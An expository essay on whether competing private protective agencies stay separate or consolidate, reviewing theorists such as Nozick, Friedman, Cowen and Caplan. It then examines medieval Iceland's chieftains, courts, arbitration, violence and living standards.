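# Competing private enforcers in history: do they stay separate or consolidate?

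## Why competing protective agencies might merge or stay separate

In most countries today, the state runs the police and the highest courts and claims a monopoly on the lawful use of force. Some societies have managed without such a monopoly, and since the early 1970s a small group of economists and philosophers has debated whether a modern society could. The American economists Murray Rothbard and David Friedman proposed that private firms should sell policing and justice much as other firms sell insurance, which supporters call anarcho-capitalism. In Rothbard's scheme, as summarised in EconLog (2009), police firms would sell subscriptions and hire courts to settle disputes between them, and law would develop as the courts competed for customers.

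In this debate, a protective agency is an organisation that defends its clients' rights and enforces their claims against others in return for payment or support. The term covers a company with subscribers, but also a chieftain whose followers fight for him because he helps them in court. Polycentric law is a legal order in which several bodies make, judge or enforce law over the same territory and none of them is supreme. An order can be polycentric in only one respect. For example, a city may have a dozen rival arbitrators for adjudication (deciding who is in the right) but a single police force for enforcement (making the loser comply). Those arbitrators have a state backstop, meaning a government that could step in with force if the private system failed, even if it never does.

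People turned to history to learn whether competition between protective agencies is stable. If a society starts with many agencies, they might go on competing indefinitely. They might instead consolidate, with many independent enforcers becoming one or a few through merger, purchase, conquest or absorption. Or they might stay separate in name but collude, agreeing to act together against clients or newcomers. Consolidation and collusion should both be harder when clients can freely change enforcers (exit) and newcomers can freely start enforcing (entry).

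Nobody has ever set up an anarcho-capitalist society, as the economist Daniel Sutter, who is sceptical of the idea, pointed out, so both sides have had to argue from societies that only partly resemble one. Bell's *Privately Produced Law* lists the cases advocates favour: the Yurok of northern California, the Ifugao of northern Luzon in the Philippines, Celtic Ireland, and medieval Iceland, which Friedman studied. In an essay for Cato Unbound, the economist Peter Leeson starts from the theoretical case made by Rothbard and Friedman and claims that self-governance works better in practice than most people expect. Critics answer that nearly every inhabited place on earth now has a government. Understanding what any of these cases could prove requires knowing the theories they are supposed to test.

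### Nozick's three outcomes

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) tries to show that a state could arise without anyone intending to create one. He starts from John Locke's state of nature, in which people have rights but no government, and each person may defend himself and punish those who wrong him. Friends and neighbours form groups in which everyone answers the call of any member. Because everyone is always on call and a quarrelsome member can summon the whole group, people pay specialists to do the work. The group also adopts a procedure for deciding who is right when two members are in dispute. Several such agencies then sell protection in the same area.

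Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering when a client of one protective agency accuses a client of another and the two agencies reach different verdicts. In the first, the agencies fight, the same one always wins, and the loser's clients move to the winner because they are badly protected. In the second, each agency wins the battles near its own centre of power. Clients who live in the area the rival controls either move house or change agency, and the border between the agencies sees about as much conflict as a border between states. In the third, the agencies are evenly matched. They fight to a draw, or foresee that they would, and agree to accept a third judge's decisions when they disagree. Many agencies may still operate, but Nozick describes them as parts of "one unified federal judicial system". In all three cases, he says, almost everyone in a given area ends up under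 a common system that judges between their claims and enforces their rights, which closely resembles a minimal state.

Nozick argues that the market for protection behaves differently from the market for bread because protection is a relative good. Clients buy protection against other people, so its value depends on how strong those people's protectors are. A second-best protector, unlike a second-best loaf, may be useless in the one dispute that matters, and it becomes less useful with each neighbour who signs up with the strongest agency. Customers therefore do not settle for the lesser product, and the weaker companies fall into what he calls a declining spiral.

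In Nozick's argument, the losing agency collapses because its clients are free to leave. Anarcho-capitalists count on the same freedom to keep agencies honest. If Nozick is right about the relative value of protection, clients' free choice speeds up consolidation.

The weakest part of Nozick's argument is the case of evenly matched agencies. He treats any agreed system of appeals as a single federal judiciary, which comes close to making his conclusion true by definition. Two countries that submit a border dispute to the same tribunal do not become one state. Rothbard's position relies on this distinction. According to Libertarianism.org's essay on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, both men accepted that honest agencies could link themselves through arbitration and could use force against outlaw agencies. Rothbard thought such an arrangement was stable and denied that it was a state, because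 no one in it held a monopoly of force. Historians therefore need to check whether nominally separate agencies kept their own power to enforce, as well as count them.

### Friedman's reply: fighting is expensive

A year before Nozick's book, Friedman argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* that protective agencies would avoid war because they are businesses and war is bad for business. In a passage that the Libertarian Institute quotes, each pair of agencies agrees on a court before any dispute arises, when neither knows which of its clients will turn out to be the thief and both gain from avoiding a battle. Rothbard is blunter in his reply to Nozick, which Mises Daily carries. He calls it absurd to expect agencies to fight, since warfare would alienate clients and be expensive. He adds that in any battle at least one agency must be committing aggression, which contradicts Nozick's own assumption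 that all of them act in good faith.

In a hypothetical example, two agencies dispute a claim worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning whether they fight or go to an arbitrator. Fighting costs each side 80 in wages, injuries and lost business, while arbitration costs each 5.

- Fighting: half of 100, less 80, is an expected value of −30 for each side.
- Arbitration: half of 100, less 5, is an expected value of 45 for each side.

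Both agencies strongly prefer the arbitrator. Even an agency certain of victory would net only 20 from fighting, less than the 45 it expects from a fair hearing.

But this result depends on the agencies being equally strong. If one agency is much stronger, so that it would win nine fights in ten and suffer losses of only 10, its expected value from battle is 90 less 10, or 80, while a fair arbitrator offers it 45. It will go to arbitration only if the arbitrator finds for its side at least 85 times in 100. The weaker agency will gladly accept those terms, because it expects to lose 70 by fighting (a tenth of 100, less 80). The agencies stay at peace, but the verdicts favor the stronger one. The losses from fighting are therefore a good reason to expect few battles, but a much weaker reason to expect fair courts or equal terms among agencies.

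Friedman's other argument is that the market would have too many agencies for them to conspire. Econlib, citing Friedman, gives the standard rebuttal that conspiracy is plausible with two or three agencies covering the whole United States but not with ten thousand. The number depends on economies of scale, the savings that come with being big. Friedman expected many agencies because ordinary protective work rewards size very little. A local firm can patrol a street or answer an alarm about as cheaply as a national one. That seems right for patrols and alarms, but size matters far more in a pitched battle, so his argument depends on the claim that battles will be rare.

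### Protection as a network industry

Most critics before 1992 asserted that protective agencies would band together but did not explain how. Cowen (1992) offered a mechanism in *Law as a Public Good*, arguing that protection is a network industry, in which firms must cooperate with their competitors to have anything to sell. The clearest account of this argument comes from a critic, Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*. A supermarket does not need to deal with rival supermarkets, but a bank must honour cheques drawn on other banks, and a bank that issues Visa cards depends on the Visa computer and on shops that accept Visa. Protective agencies resemble banks because an agency that cannot settle disputes peacefully with its rivals leaves its clients exposed to feuds.

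Ordinary cartels break down because members cheat by cutting prices and because newcomers undercut them. A network can counter both by expelling cheats and refusing to admit newcomers, because an agency cut off from arbitration loses its customers. Cowen's network would also hold nearly all the organised force in the society, so besides overcharging, its cartel could divide the country into exclusive territories and collect taxes.

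He turned this into a dilemma for the anarchists. They need agencies to act together against outlaws, meaning firms that shelter criminals or ignore verdicts, usually by boycotting them (refusing to deal with them). But agencies that can punish outlaws can also punish competitors, and if punishing competitors costs too much, so does punishing outlaws.

Friedman answered in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). Cowen's *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994), in the same volume, restates the main points of that answer and disputes them. Friedman held that nobody has to organise against outlaws, because a firm that settles every quarrel by violence has higher costs and loses customers, as a badly run grocer does. He expected a very large number of agencies, too many for a conspiracy. He also thought businessmen were less likely to seize power than government officials, whom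 he considered hungrier for it, and that the real restraint on a coup in either system is what the men with guns think.

Cowen conceded that outlaw agencies would fail, but for a different reason. An agency that promised never to hand over its guilty clients might do very well if it faced only market forces. It fails because other agencies cut it off or threaten it, and they can do the same to an honest firm that refuses to join a cartel. Cowen also argued that the number of independent sources of final judgement matters, rather than the number of firms. Modern countries, for example, have many police forces that work together as one system. If agencies were too numerous and scattered to form a wide network, he thought the likely result was many small local cartels, which he compared to the Swiss confederacy as opposed to a united Europe. He expected some of these cartels to merge over time.

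The point about final judgement is the strongest in the exchange, because it separates the number of firms from the number of powers. Friedman's reliance on large numbers faces a further difficulty, which neither man pressed. Small agencies would need their neighbours' cooperation more often than big ones, since more of their clients' disputes would involve other agencies' clients. In a network industry, splitting firms into smaller ones may therefore increase the dependence on one another that makes collusion possible.

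### Which cooperation enforces itself?

Caplan disputed the symmetry in Cowen's dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of boycott. Refusing to deal with a thief is a self-interested boycott, because a merchant who knows that a man steals will avoid him without being forced to. Refusing to deal with a firm because it charges low prices is what Caplan called an altruistic boycott, because the firm that refuses gives up a profitable trade for the benefit of the whole industry. Agencies could therefore suppress outlaws without being able to hold a cartel together.

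A decade later, Caplan and Edward Stringham put the distinction in more general terms in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003). They contrast self-enforcing interaction, where each party does best by keeping to the arrangement if the others do, with interaction that needs outside punishment to survive. Driving on the agreed side of the road is the standard example of self-enforcement. They say arbitration is similar, since an agency that breaks away from it ends up in a war. A price cartel is a prisoner's dilemma, where each member does better by cheating whatever the rest do, so all cheat and all end up worse off.

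How strong is the temptation to cheat? Take an invented industry in which each agency earns 10 a year under competition and 20 a year in a cartel. An agency that secretly undercuts the rest takes 60 in the year of its betrayal, after which the cartel collapses and everyone goes back to 10. The answer depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight an agency gives to next year's money compared with this year's: at 0.8, a payment of 100 due in a year counts as 80 today. Staying loyal for ever is worth 20/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 60 now plus 10 a year from next year on, or 60 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Loyalty pays when

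20/(1 − δ) ≥ 60 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 0.8. Below that level the cartel falls apart.

A discount factor of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25 per cent a year, so a patient, solvent firm in this example would stay loyal. This is a reason to be cautious about any general claim that cartels must fail. Cartels usually fail because cheating is hard to detect. If the others need two years to notice the undercutting and the cheat collects 60 in each year, the threshold rises to about 0.89, and with three years it passes 0.92. Hidden discounts are easy to offer in protection, because an agency can quietly provide quicker response or an extra guard at the official price.

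Caplan also thought it a mistake to treat all networks alike. Credit cards are a strong network, since a bank can hardly launch a card alone. The American Economic Association is a weak one, since an economist expelled from it would lose access to some conferences but keep his job. By most of his tests, protection is a weak network. Crime is mostly local, so twenty firms in Los Angeles would deal with one another often but hardly ever with firms in Boston. Serious disputes are few and each is different, so agreements between pairs of firms suit them better than a central system. Much of an agency's work, such as guarding buildings and walking people home, needs no network at all. Caplan presented this as speculation and said he would want more research on network industries before committing himself.

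Banking history offers some evidence that members can leave a network even when it is the only one in the market. The Suffolk Bank of Boston ran a network that cleared other banks' notes. Many members resented its rules, and a good many of them left for a rival, the Bank of Mutual Redemption, when it opened in 1858. But they only had to move their accounts and did not face the threat of armed force, as members leaving a network of protective agencies might.

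### The newcomer who gets no arbitrator

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that a cartel needs more cooperation than arbitration does, but deny that agreeing to arbitrate is as easy as agreeing to drive on the right. They describe a quarrel between two agencies, Able and Baker, as a game in which each may challenge or back down. Each would most like to challenge while the other backs down, but would rather back down than fight. The game has two stable, peaceful outcomes, one in which Baker always backs down and one in which Able does. At least one of them violates someone's rights, because the agency that backs down may be the one whose client was robbed. Clients will also gradually move to the agency that does not back down, so the agencies consolidate as Nozick described, with very little fighting.

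An arbitrator can improve on this by telling the agencies, based on evidence, whose turn it is to back down. For that to work, the agencies must decide who belongs to the scheme, who may arbitrate, what rules apply and what happens to a member that ignores a ruling. They must keep making these decisions as arbitrators retire and new agencies appear. The agencies end up with something like a club that has a membership list and can expel members.

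Cowen and Sutter imagine a new agency, Young Guns, entering the market. The club votes not to admit it and forbids members to arbitrate with it. In every dispute, Young Guns must then either fight, which is ruinous, or give in, which makes it worthless to its clients. More subtly, the club can offer arbitration before its own judges and instruct them to give Young Guns just enough to prevent a battle. The club can also use its power against existing members. If two-thirds of the club object to one agency letting its clients use drugs, they can threaten to expel it unless it changes its law.

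Suppose the other agencies in the invented cartel can shut a cheat out of arbitration altogether, so that after its one good year it earns nothing instead of 10 a year. Staying loyal is then worthwhile when 20/(1 − δ) ≥ 60, that is, when δ is at least 2/3. Exclusion therefore makes a cartel possible among some agencies that would otherwise be too impatient or too short of money to keep one.

Exclusion also hurts the members who enforce it. Every member that refuses to arbitrate with Young Guns must be ready to fight Young Guns, and each would prefer that some other member did so. Suppose the agencies' δ is exactly 2/3 and the loyal members lose all their earnings during the boycott, after which the cartel's 20 a year resumes. Going back to ordinary competition at once is worth 30 to each of them. A boycott that succeeds after one year is worth 40, so they will carry it out, but one that takes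 two years is worth only about 27, so they will not. The threat of a boycott therefore won't deter a cheat with enough savings to last two years.

Mises Wire's *Does Cartelization Threaten the Feasibility of Anarcho-Capitalism?* defends the anarchist position but calls the cartel argument one of the strongest against it. The article describes how a cartel's boycott of a departing member might unravel. In its example, an agency with a tenth of the market leaves the cartel. A second agency announces that it will keep dealing with the first, and wins customers who want no part in the quarrel. The others must now exclude both, and each further defection makes exclusion more expensive for those who remain. The article adds that managers have personal reasons to be wary of a cartel, because an armed cartel is a political body and its smaller members may become its first victims.

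Cowen and Sutter replied to some of these objections. They argued that a member that stands firm against a newcomer also protects its own trade, because clients desert an agency that gives way. The club can also share the cost of a fight and punish arbitrators who serve outsiders, and arbitrators are much easier to watch than prices. They admitted that price-fixing is harder, that the club might not manage it at first, and that their final step, from a closed club to compulsory taxation, is more speculative. Nozick had doubted that boycotts would restrain an aggressive agency, because they work only if little can be kept secret and if people will forgo the better coverage that an outlaw may offer. If he was right, boycotts would also do little to protect a cartel from newcomers.

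The argument about entry is the strongest in the exchange. Cowen and Sutter need to assume only a modest amount of organisation to keep newcomers out, and advocates of arbitration must already assume a fair amount. Their real-world parallels are less convincing. American colleges founded the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. It later capped what colleges could give their players, and a rival association did not stop it. This is a good example of a coordinating body becoming a cartel, but the colleges competed in a country with courts and police, and they could not use force against each other. The existence of governments everywhere is even weaker evidence of collusion, because conquest would explain it equally well.

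### Force, scale and bandits

The cartel debate treats agencies as firms that happen to be armed, while another group of theorists starts from the fact that they are armed. Sutter, in *Asymmetric power relations and cooperation in anarchy*, observed that advocates assume clients can change agencies as shoppers change shops. Shoppers can do so because a state protects their property and enforces their contracts. In a society of private agencies, the agency itself is armed and could use force to stop a client from leaving. A theory of such a society therefore has to explain why clients would be free to leave. Sutter assumed several agencies that never collude and still found that they could turn into exploitative gangs, although he also looked for conditions under which clients might have enough power to resist.

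In *Anarcho-Capitalism Stability*, an internet posting, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) notes that military coordination seems to have strong economies of scale. Even a society with many private legal systems would therefore probably need one central defence force, which might also enforce contracts between them. In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, Hanson (2000) agrees with Friedman about outlaws and sees some room for Caplan's optimism about weak networks, but considers the danger of collusion too great to leave unchecked. He therefore proposes private law under a central power that handles only national defence and antitrust. Such a power might exceed its limits, and Hanson hopes public opinion would restrain it.

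The economist Mancur Olson explained why one armed group might settle down to rule. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves, so his victims have little reason to produce. A bandit strong enough to keep the others out does better to stay, take a regular share and leave people enough to make planting next year's crop worthwhile. He also gains from building roads and keeping order, since a richer population yields more tribute. In Olson's account, this "stationary bandit" becomes a government out of self-interest, and his subjects may prefer him to the rovers.

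Such a ruler behaves well only as long as it benefits him. Boix (2014), in *State Building in Historical Perspective*, explains that this is a problem for theories that treat government as a contract between ruler and ruled, because a ruler with a monopoly of force has little or no reason to keep his side of the bargain. The historian Charles Tilly applies this idea to Europe in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, comparing states to protection rackets that have the advantage of legitimacy.

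*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) models competition among several such rulers, starting from a society with no collective protection. People choose to farm or to rob, and each farmer divides his effort between growing food and guarding it. In the simplest example, a farmer keeps a share of his crop equal to the share of his effort he spends guarding it. Farmers then spend half their effort guarding, half the population robs, and the society produces a quarter of what it could in peace.

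Guards who watch many farms at once work more efficiently, so whoever organises them can gain. If a single ruler does so, bandits may disappear, but farmers may still be worse off. In one example from Konrad and Skaperdas, where the ruler can extract more easily than bandits can, security becomes perfect, but a farmer's income falls from 1/4 to 4/27 (about 0.15) because he spends two-thirds of his effort keeping his crop from the ruler. Total output is lower than under anarchy if the ruler's elite corps makes up more than a sixth of the population. Konrad and Skaperdas use this result to challenge the more optimistic account of a self-interested ruler's effect on output that Olson gave in a paper with Martin McGuire.

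With free entry, new lords appear as long as a lord earns more than a peasant. Each lord needs guards against bandits and warriors against other lords, so each newcomer means more warriors and fewer people at work. By the time entry stops, supporting the fighting men uses up almost all the gain from organised protection, and output is back near its level under anarchy. Self-governing villages serve their members best when there are no predators, but they do badly beside lords because they must stay small to avoid free-riding and so spend too much per head on defence. The two economists found no example in which such villages survived alongside lords in the long run, though they do not rule it out under other assumptions.

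Friedman's agencies compete on price for clients who may leave, whereas Konrad and Skaperdas's lords use warriors to compete for land, and the peasants go with the land. Under Konrad and Skaperdas's assumptions, rival lords can persist, as in Nozick's case of agencies that each dominate a territory, but the peasants don't benefit. A historical system with many enforcers therefore counts in Friedman's favor only if the people under it could leave one enforcer for another.

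### Four questions for every case

The theories differ over facts that a historian can sometimes check by asking four questions. The first is who controlled the use of force. The answer separates systems with rival enforcers from those with rival judges and a single enforcer, and from those with no enforcement beyond boycotts. It also shows whether seemingly separate agencies answered to one final power, as Cowen suspected they would.

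One factor is whether clients could leave their protector. A formal right to switch means little if the old protector would burn the client's barn in retaliation. A related factor is whether new agencies could enter the market, because Cowen and Sutter expect established agencies to shut out newcomers well before they fix prices.

Private arbitrators who know that a court will enforce their awards face a different problem from chieftains with no king above them, so their good conduct is weak evidence about a society without a government. The same applies if the state was distant but the parties expected it to step in.

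If a foreign king annexed a system of competing agencies, we learn little from its end about whether agencies left to themselves would merge. Nozick's argument gains direct support if agencies buy one another out or one conquers the rest, while Friedman's gains support if they survive side by side for centuries with their clients free to move. Many systems ended for several reasons at once, and in those cases it matters whether power had already gathered in a few hands when the outsider arrived.

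## How private enforcement worked in medieval Iceland

Settlers, most of them Norwegian, began arriving in Iceland around 870 and had taken up the usable land by about 930. They found almost nobody to fight, and the island was too far from Europe to invade easily, so they never had to organise a common defence. They made laws and held courts, but they had no king, army or police. This arrangement, which historians call the Icelandic Commonwealth, lasted until 1262–64, when the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler.

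Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979) drew economists' attention to the Commonwealth. He wrote that a mad economist might almost have invented its institutions to test how far markets could replace government. The case matters to the debate over protective agencies because Icelanders had no state to fall back on if private enforcement failed, until the Norwegian crown began to intervene in the thirteenth century.

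Historians know the system from law collections and sagas. *Grágás*, the name for several private collections of Icelandic law copied in the thirteenth century, sets out the rules, which people may not always have followed. The sagas are prose narratives, many of them about feuds and lawsuits. Those about the tenth and early eleventh centuries were written some 250 to 300 years after the events, and their writers chose quarrels that made good stories.

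### Chieftains, assemblies and courts

The protective agencies of the Commonwealth were chieftains, or *goðar* (singular *goði*). Each *goði* owned all or part of a *goðorð*, a chieftaincy that carried a vote in the national legislature and usually the right to appoint judges. He could sell it, give it away, share it with a partner or leave it to his heirs.

Every farmer had to attach himself to a chieftain, and Kerekes and Williamson argue in *Discovering Law* that competition for these farmers kept chieftains honest. A farmer could choose any chieftain in his quarter of the country, and the two renewed the tie each year unless either declined. Because a chieftaincy had no territory, one chieftain's followers lived among the followers of his rivals, and a dissatisfied farmer could change chieftains without moving. In Nozick's second outcome, by contrast, each agency dominates the land around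 its own centre.

To use force, a chieftain also relied on his relatives, his friends and the farmers who followed him. If he had few followers, he could neither protect a client nor frighten an opponent. He could require one in nine of his better-off followers to come with him to the national assembly, and those who stayed at home paid towards the travellers' costs. A chieftain whose following shrank lost standing and might have to sell his chieftaincy.

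Chieftaincies were limited to 36 at first, 39 after a reform of about 965 and then 48, so an ambitious farmer could become a chieftain only by buying, inheriting or sharing an existing one. Chieftains were also the only voting members of the legislature. They partly resembled Cowen and Sutter's closed club, which decides whom to admit, but individual chieftains could sell their places.

The courts met at public assemblies, thirteen of which were local and met each spring. Three chieftains ran each local assembly, and each chieftain appointed twelve farmers to its court of 36 judges. The national assembly, the Althing, met for two weeks every June. From about 965 it had four Quarter Courts, one for each quarter of the country. Each of the 36 original chieftaincies supplied four judges, who drew lots to decide which court they would sit in. This made it hard for a litigant to know in advance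 who would hear his case.

A verdict in a Quarter Court needed the agreement of 31 of the 36 judges, so six dissenters could block it. A powerful defendant with a few friends among the judges could produce a deadlock. In about 1005 the Icelanders added a Fifth Court, which decided deadlocked cases by simple majority. For the Fifth Court, each of the 48 chieftaincies named one judge, and the litigants then removed twelve, leaving 36.

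The legislature, the *lögrétta*, amended the law and elected the lawspeaker, the country's only public official. He served for three years and recited a third of the laws each summer. He had no power to arrest anyone or carry out a judgment.

### From a killing to a verdict

Gogłoza (2020), in *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth*, reconstructs from *Grágás* what the law required of a killer. Within twelve hours he had to go to the first house where he would be safe from the dead man's relatives and tell an adult there what he had done. He also had to protect the body from birds and wild animals and say where it lay. If he failed to do these things, he was legally a murderer and could no longer plead self-defence.

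When a man was killed, the right to sue belonged first to his adult legitimate son. If there was no suitable son, it went to the victim's father, then his brothers, then more distant male relatives. If none of them was alive, the victim's chieftain could bring the case, and if he did nothing, any free adult man could. Someone who killed a man without family could therefore still be sued.

The son could bring the suit himself or transfer it to someone stronger. To transfer it, he made a formal agreement before at least two witnesses. The agreement stated whether the recipient could settle out of court. The recipient could not normally pass the claim on again. Most recipients were chieftains or leading farmers who knew the law and could gather supporters. They took a fee from the compensation or accepted a promise of help in a future dispute. The killer also had to transfer his defense, because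 the law barred him from the assemblies. If he attended anyway, he lost every case he had pending there.

Friedman thinks transferable claims answer an old objection to private enforcement, that it leaves the poor defenceless. A poor man's claim was property that someone able to enforce it might want to acquire. Gogłoza accepts that transfers protected weak victims but adds that the stronger party almost always dictated the terms, and that in some sagas powerful men use violence to make victims hand over their claims. A transfer could deter an attacker even when the victim got very little from it, because the attacker paid the same whoever collected.

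The prosecutor had to summon the accused at least two weeks before the assembly met. Local courts tried minor offences that carried a fine, and Quarter Courts tried killings, which could lead to outlawry. The judges decided only whether the accused had done the deed, because the law fixed the penalty. Fines were 3, 6 or 12 marks. According to *Przemoc w średniowiecznej Islandii* ("Violence in Medieval Iceland", Gogłoza 2018), even the smallest fine equalled the cost of keeping a grown man for three years.

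Outlawry was more serious. A lesser outlaw forfeited his property and had to leave Iceland for three years. If he stayed, he became a full outlaw. Anyone could kill a full outlaw without penalty, and nobody could lawfully feed him, shelter him or help him leave Iceland. An intermediate sentence let the outlaw leave but never return.

If the killer lost, the son and his backers had to carry out the sentence. A chieftain would hold a special court to confiscate the outlaw's property, but no officer came to seize it, and the prosecutors needed enough men to deal with resistance. In Friedman's account, resisting became steadily harder because anyone who helped the outlaw broke the law and faced a suit of his own, so the loser's side made new enemies as the quarrel went on. The Fifth Court tried people accused of helping full outlaws.

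This mechanism needs no central authority, but it needs many people who will join the stronger and more lawful side, and it works badly when the two sides are evenly matched. The feud between the chieftains Einarr Þorgilsson and Hvamm-Sturla shows how it could fail. It began around 1157 with a dispute over the paternity of a child born to Einarr's sister. The two men took their quarrel to the Althing, where the court sentenced each of them to three years' exile. The feud continued despite the verdicts. The two men confiscated each other's property, and a year later Einarr looted Sturla's farm and set fire to it.

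### Why most disputes went to arbitration

The historian Jón Viðar Sigurðsson believes this made the courts poorly suited to settling cases. In *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, he notes that the sagas often mention people preparing cases for court but less often describe a court deciding one. He argues that chieftains used lawsuits mainly to put pressure on opponents, and that almost all major disputes ended in arbitration. Other leading historians of the period, Jesse Byock and William Ian Miller, treat arbitration as one method among several. Sigurðsson replies that Byock and Miller did not always follow disputes from start to finish. His own cases come from the sagas, so they mostly involve chieftains and their friends.

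Arbitration began with mediators, often people with friends on both sides, who arranged a truce. The parties then shook hands on an agreement to accept the arbitrators' decision, and usually each named the same number of arbitrators. Under *Grágás*, two arbitrators who could not agree had to draw lots. Arbitrators could award compensation but could not impose outlawry or take away land or a chieftaincy unless the parties had agreed to this beforehand. They set the harm to one side against the harm to the other and awarded the difference. The killing in our example would therefore most likely have ended in a payment to the family, and the threat of the outlawry that the law prescribed gave the killer's side a reason to negotiate.

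Chieftains took part as arbitrators in about three-quarters of the cases Sigurðsson studied, churchmen in about a quarter and ordinary householders in about a fifth (some panels were mixed). The parties wanted an arbitrator at least as powerful as themselves, because defying such a man would insult him and perhaps make him an enemy. The arbitrator had reason to show restraint because he might be a party to a similar dispute in a few years, with one of the current litigants as his judge.

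A dispute of about 1180 shows how much depended on the arbitrator's strength. The wife of the chieftain Páll Sölvason tried to gouge out one of Hvamm-Sturla's eyes and wounded him in the face. After mediation, Páll's side granted Sturla self-judgement, the right to set his own compensation. This was an honour, and the recipient was expected to ask for a moderate sum. Sturla asked for 240 hundreds, the value of 240 cows.

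Páll refused to pay and turned to Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland, who forced Sturla to lower his demand. Jón then offered to foster Sturla's son Snorri, invited Sturla to a church feast and gave him presents. The final award was 30 hundreds, an eighth of the original claim. Sturla lost most of the money but kept his honour and gained a tie to Jón.

The outcome fits Friedman's prediction that protective agencies will avoid battle. But Páll escaped a ruinous demand because he could get help from someone stronger than Sturla. A farmer with a weak chieftain might have had to pay. Jón had also helped to end the long feud between Sturla and Einarr. In 1172, the year after Sturla defeated Einarr in battle, the two men accepted a joint award from Jón and another great chieftain, Gizurr Hallsson. These two disputes give limited support to Cowen's suggestion that observers should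 count the sources of final judgment as well as the agencies.

Sigurðsson's account also suggests that competition rewarded chieftains for being loyal and effective advocates, not necessarily for being just. A householder could leave a chieftain who failed to support him, so a chieftain had to take up a follower's case whether or not it was a good one. If he refused, his other followers would wonder whether they could count on him. The pressure towards fair outcomes came from the need to find terms that the chieftains on both sides could accept.

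### How violent was the system?

In *Przemoc w średniowiecznej Islandii*, Gogłoza argues that life in medieval Iceland was calmer than a literal reading of the sagas suggests. The longest and most famous saga, *Njáls saga*, contains 94 acts of violence in about 330 modern pages. But the sagas mostly describe chieftains and prosperous farmers, the only people with enough money and friends to sustain a long feud. Quarrels among poorer people, or between poor people and their superiors, were less bloody.

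Friedman offered a number. He took an estimate that about 350 people died in battle or by execution over 52 years, in a population of about 70,000. The period was the last and most violent of the Commonwealth, when a few families were fighting for control of the island. The calculation is:

- 350 deaths ÷ 52 years = about 6.7 deaths a year
- 6.7 ÷ 70,000 = about 9.6 deaths a year per 100,000 people

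This was close to the US rate of murder and manslaughter when Friedman was writing. The Icelandic system looks good if its worst years, without police, were no deadlier than ordinary years in a rich modern country.

The two rates measure different things, though. A modern homicide rate counts people killed in robberies, domestic quarrels and drunken fights, but not soldiers killed in war or convicts executed by the state. Friedman's figure counts only deaths in the battles and executions, and nobody knows how many other private killings there were. The population is uncertain too. Gogłoza gives a range of 40,000 to 70,000, and at the lower figure, the same 350 deaths come to 16.8 per 100,000 a year.

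Friedman's figure comes from a civil war, however, so it probably overstates deaths from organised fighting in earlier, calmer times. Byock, whom Kerekes and Williamson quote, found that Iceland's first three centuries had almost no pitched battles of the kind common elsewhere in Scandinavia. Friedman's calculation is good evidence that the fighting at the end was small in scale, but it does not measure an ordinary Icelander's risk of dying by violence. A fair test would compare all violent deaths in Iceland with all violent deaths in another thirteenth-century country.

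### Were Icelanders poorer for having no state?

Geloso and Leeson make this kind of comparison for living standards in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?* (2020). Because every medieval society was poor by modern standards, they ask whether Icelanders lived worse than contemporaries who had governments. They look at height, wages and population, and warn repeatedly that the data are sparse and crude.

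Height reflects childhood diet, and archaeologists can estimate it from skeletons. Average heights in Iceland range from about 172 cm for the ninth to eleventh centuries to 175.2 cm for the twelfth to sixteenth. Most of the Norwegian, English and Scottish averages are somewhat lower, while the Swedish ones are mostly similar or higher. But the 175.2 cm figure comes from only six skeletons, and its date range extends about three centuries past the end of the Commonwealth. No one knows whether the skeletons belonged to rich or poor people. The heights cast doubt on the idea that Icelanders were starving, but there are too few measurements to rank countries.

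To compare wages, Geloso and Leeson started with Friedman's estimate of what a female clothmaker could earn in a year around 1200, based on the amount of cloth she could weave. They raised the estimate to 36 grams of silver to reflect newer research on weaving speeds, then multiplied it by 1.33, the ratio of men's to women's wages among English casual labourers. This gave an estimate of 47.88 grams a year for an Icelandic man. An English man on a yearly contract in the 1260s earned 310.73 grams, about six and a half times as much.

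Silver bought more in Iceland, so Geloso and Leeson compared what each wage would buy. They also subtracted a quarter to a half of the English wage, the share of farm output that they say English lords took. The table shows how much of each good a man could buy if he spent his whole year's wage on it.

| Good | English wage before lords' dues | English wage after lords' dues | Icelandic wage |
|---|---|---|---|
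| Beef (lb) | 996 | 498–747 | 739 |
| Wool (lb) | 111 | 56–83 | 142 |
| Butter (lb) | 269 | 135–202 | 106 |
| Cheese (lb) | 520 | 260–390 | 106 |
| Tallow (lb) | 220 | 110–165 | 106 |
| Dried fish | 320 | 160–240 | 319 |

Before dues, the English worker could buy more of four of the six goods than the Icelandic worker, and the same amount of fish. After dues, by Geloso and Leeson's count, each could buy more of three goods. They take this as a sign that Iceland did no worse than England, given its harsher land.

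This conclusion is fragile. Lords took their share from peasants who farmed land, and a man hired by the year may have had little or no crop to share. The basket also leaves out grain, which was the staple of the English diet and which Icelanders had to import. The beef figure assumes that an Icelandic cow yielded 750 pounds of meat. This weight comes from nineteenth-century Canada, and Geloso and Leeson admit it may be too high. If the true yield was half that, the Icelandic worker's 739 pounds of beef falls to about 370, below even the lowest English figure. However, their cow price is for a prime breeding animal. An older one sold for meat would have cost less, which would raise the Icelandic figure.

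Population is the weakest of the three measures. Iceland grew from 30,000 people in 925 to 70,000 in 1100, but the population of a newly settled island would grow under almost any institutions. Between 1100 and 1200 it did not grow, while the British Isles grew by 40 per cent, France by 29 per cent and Germany by 50 per cent. Geloso and Leeson suggest that distance from Europe's expanding trade, rather than the lack of a state, explains the gap. That may be right, but it also means that population growth before 1100 is not evidence for Icelandic institutions. Overall, the evidence gives no sign that lacking a state greatly lowered Icelanders' living standards, but it is too rough to rule out a moderate reduction.

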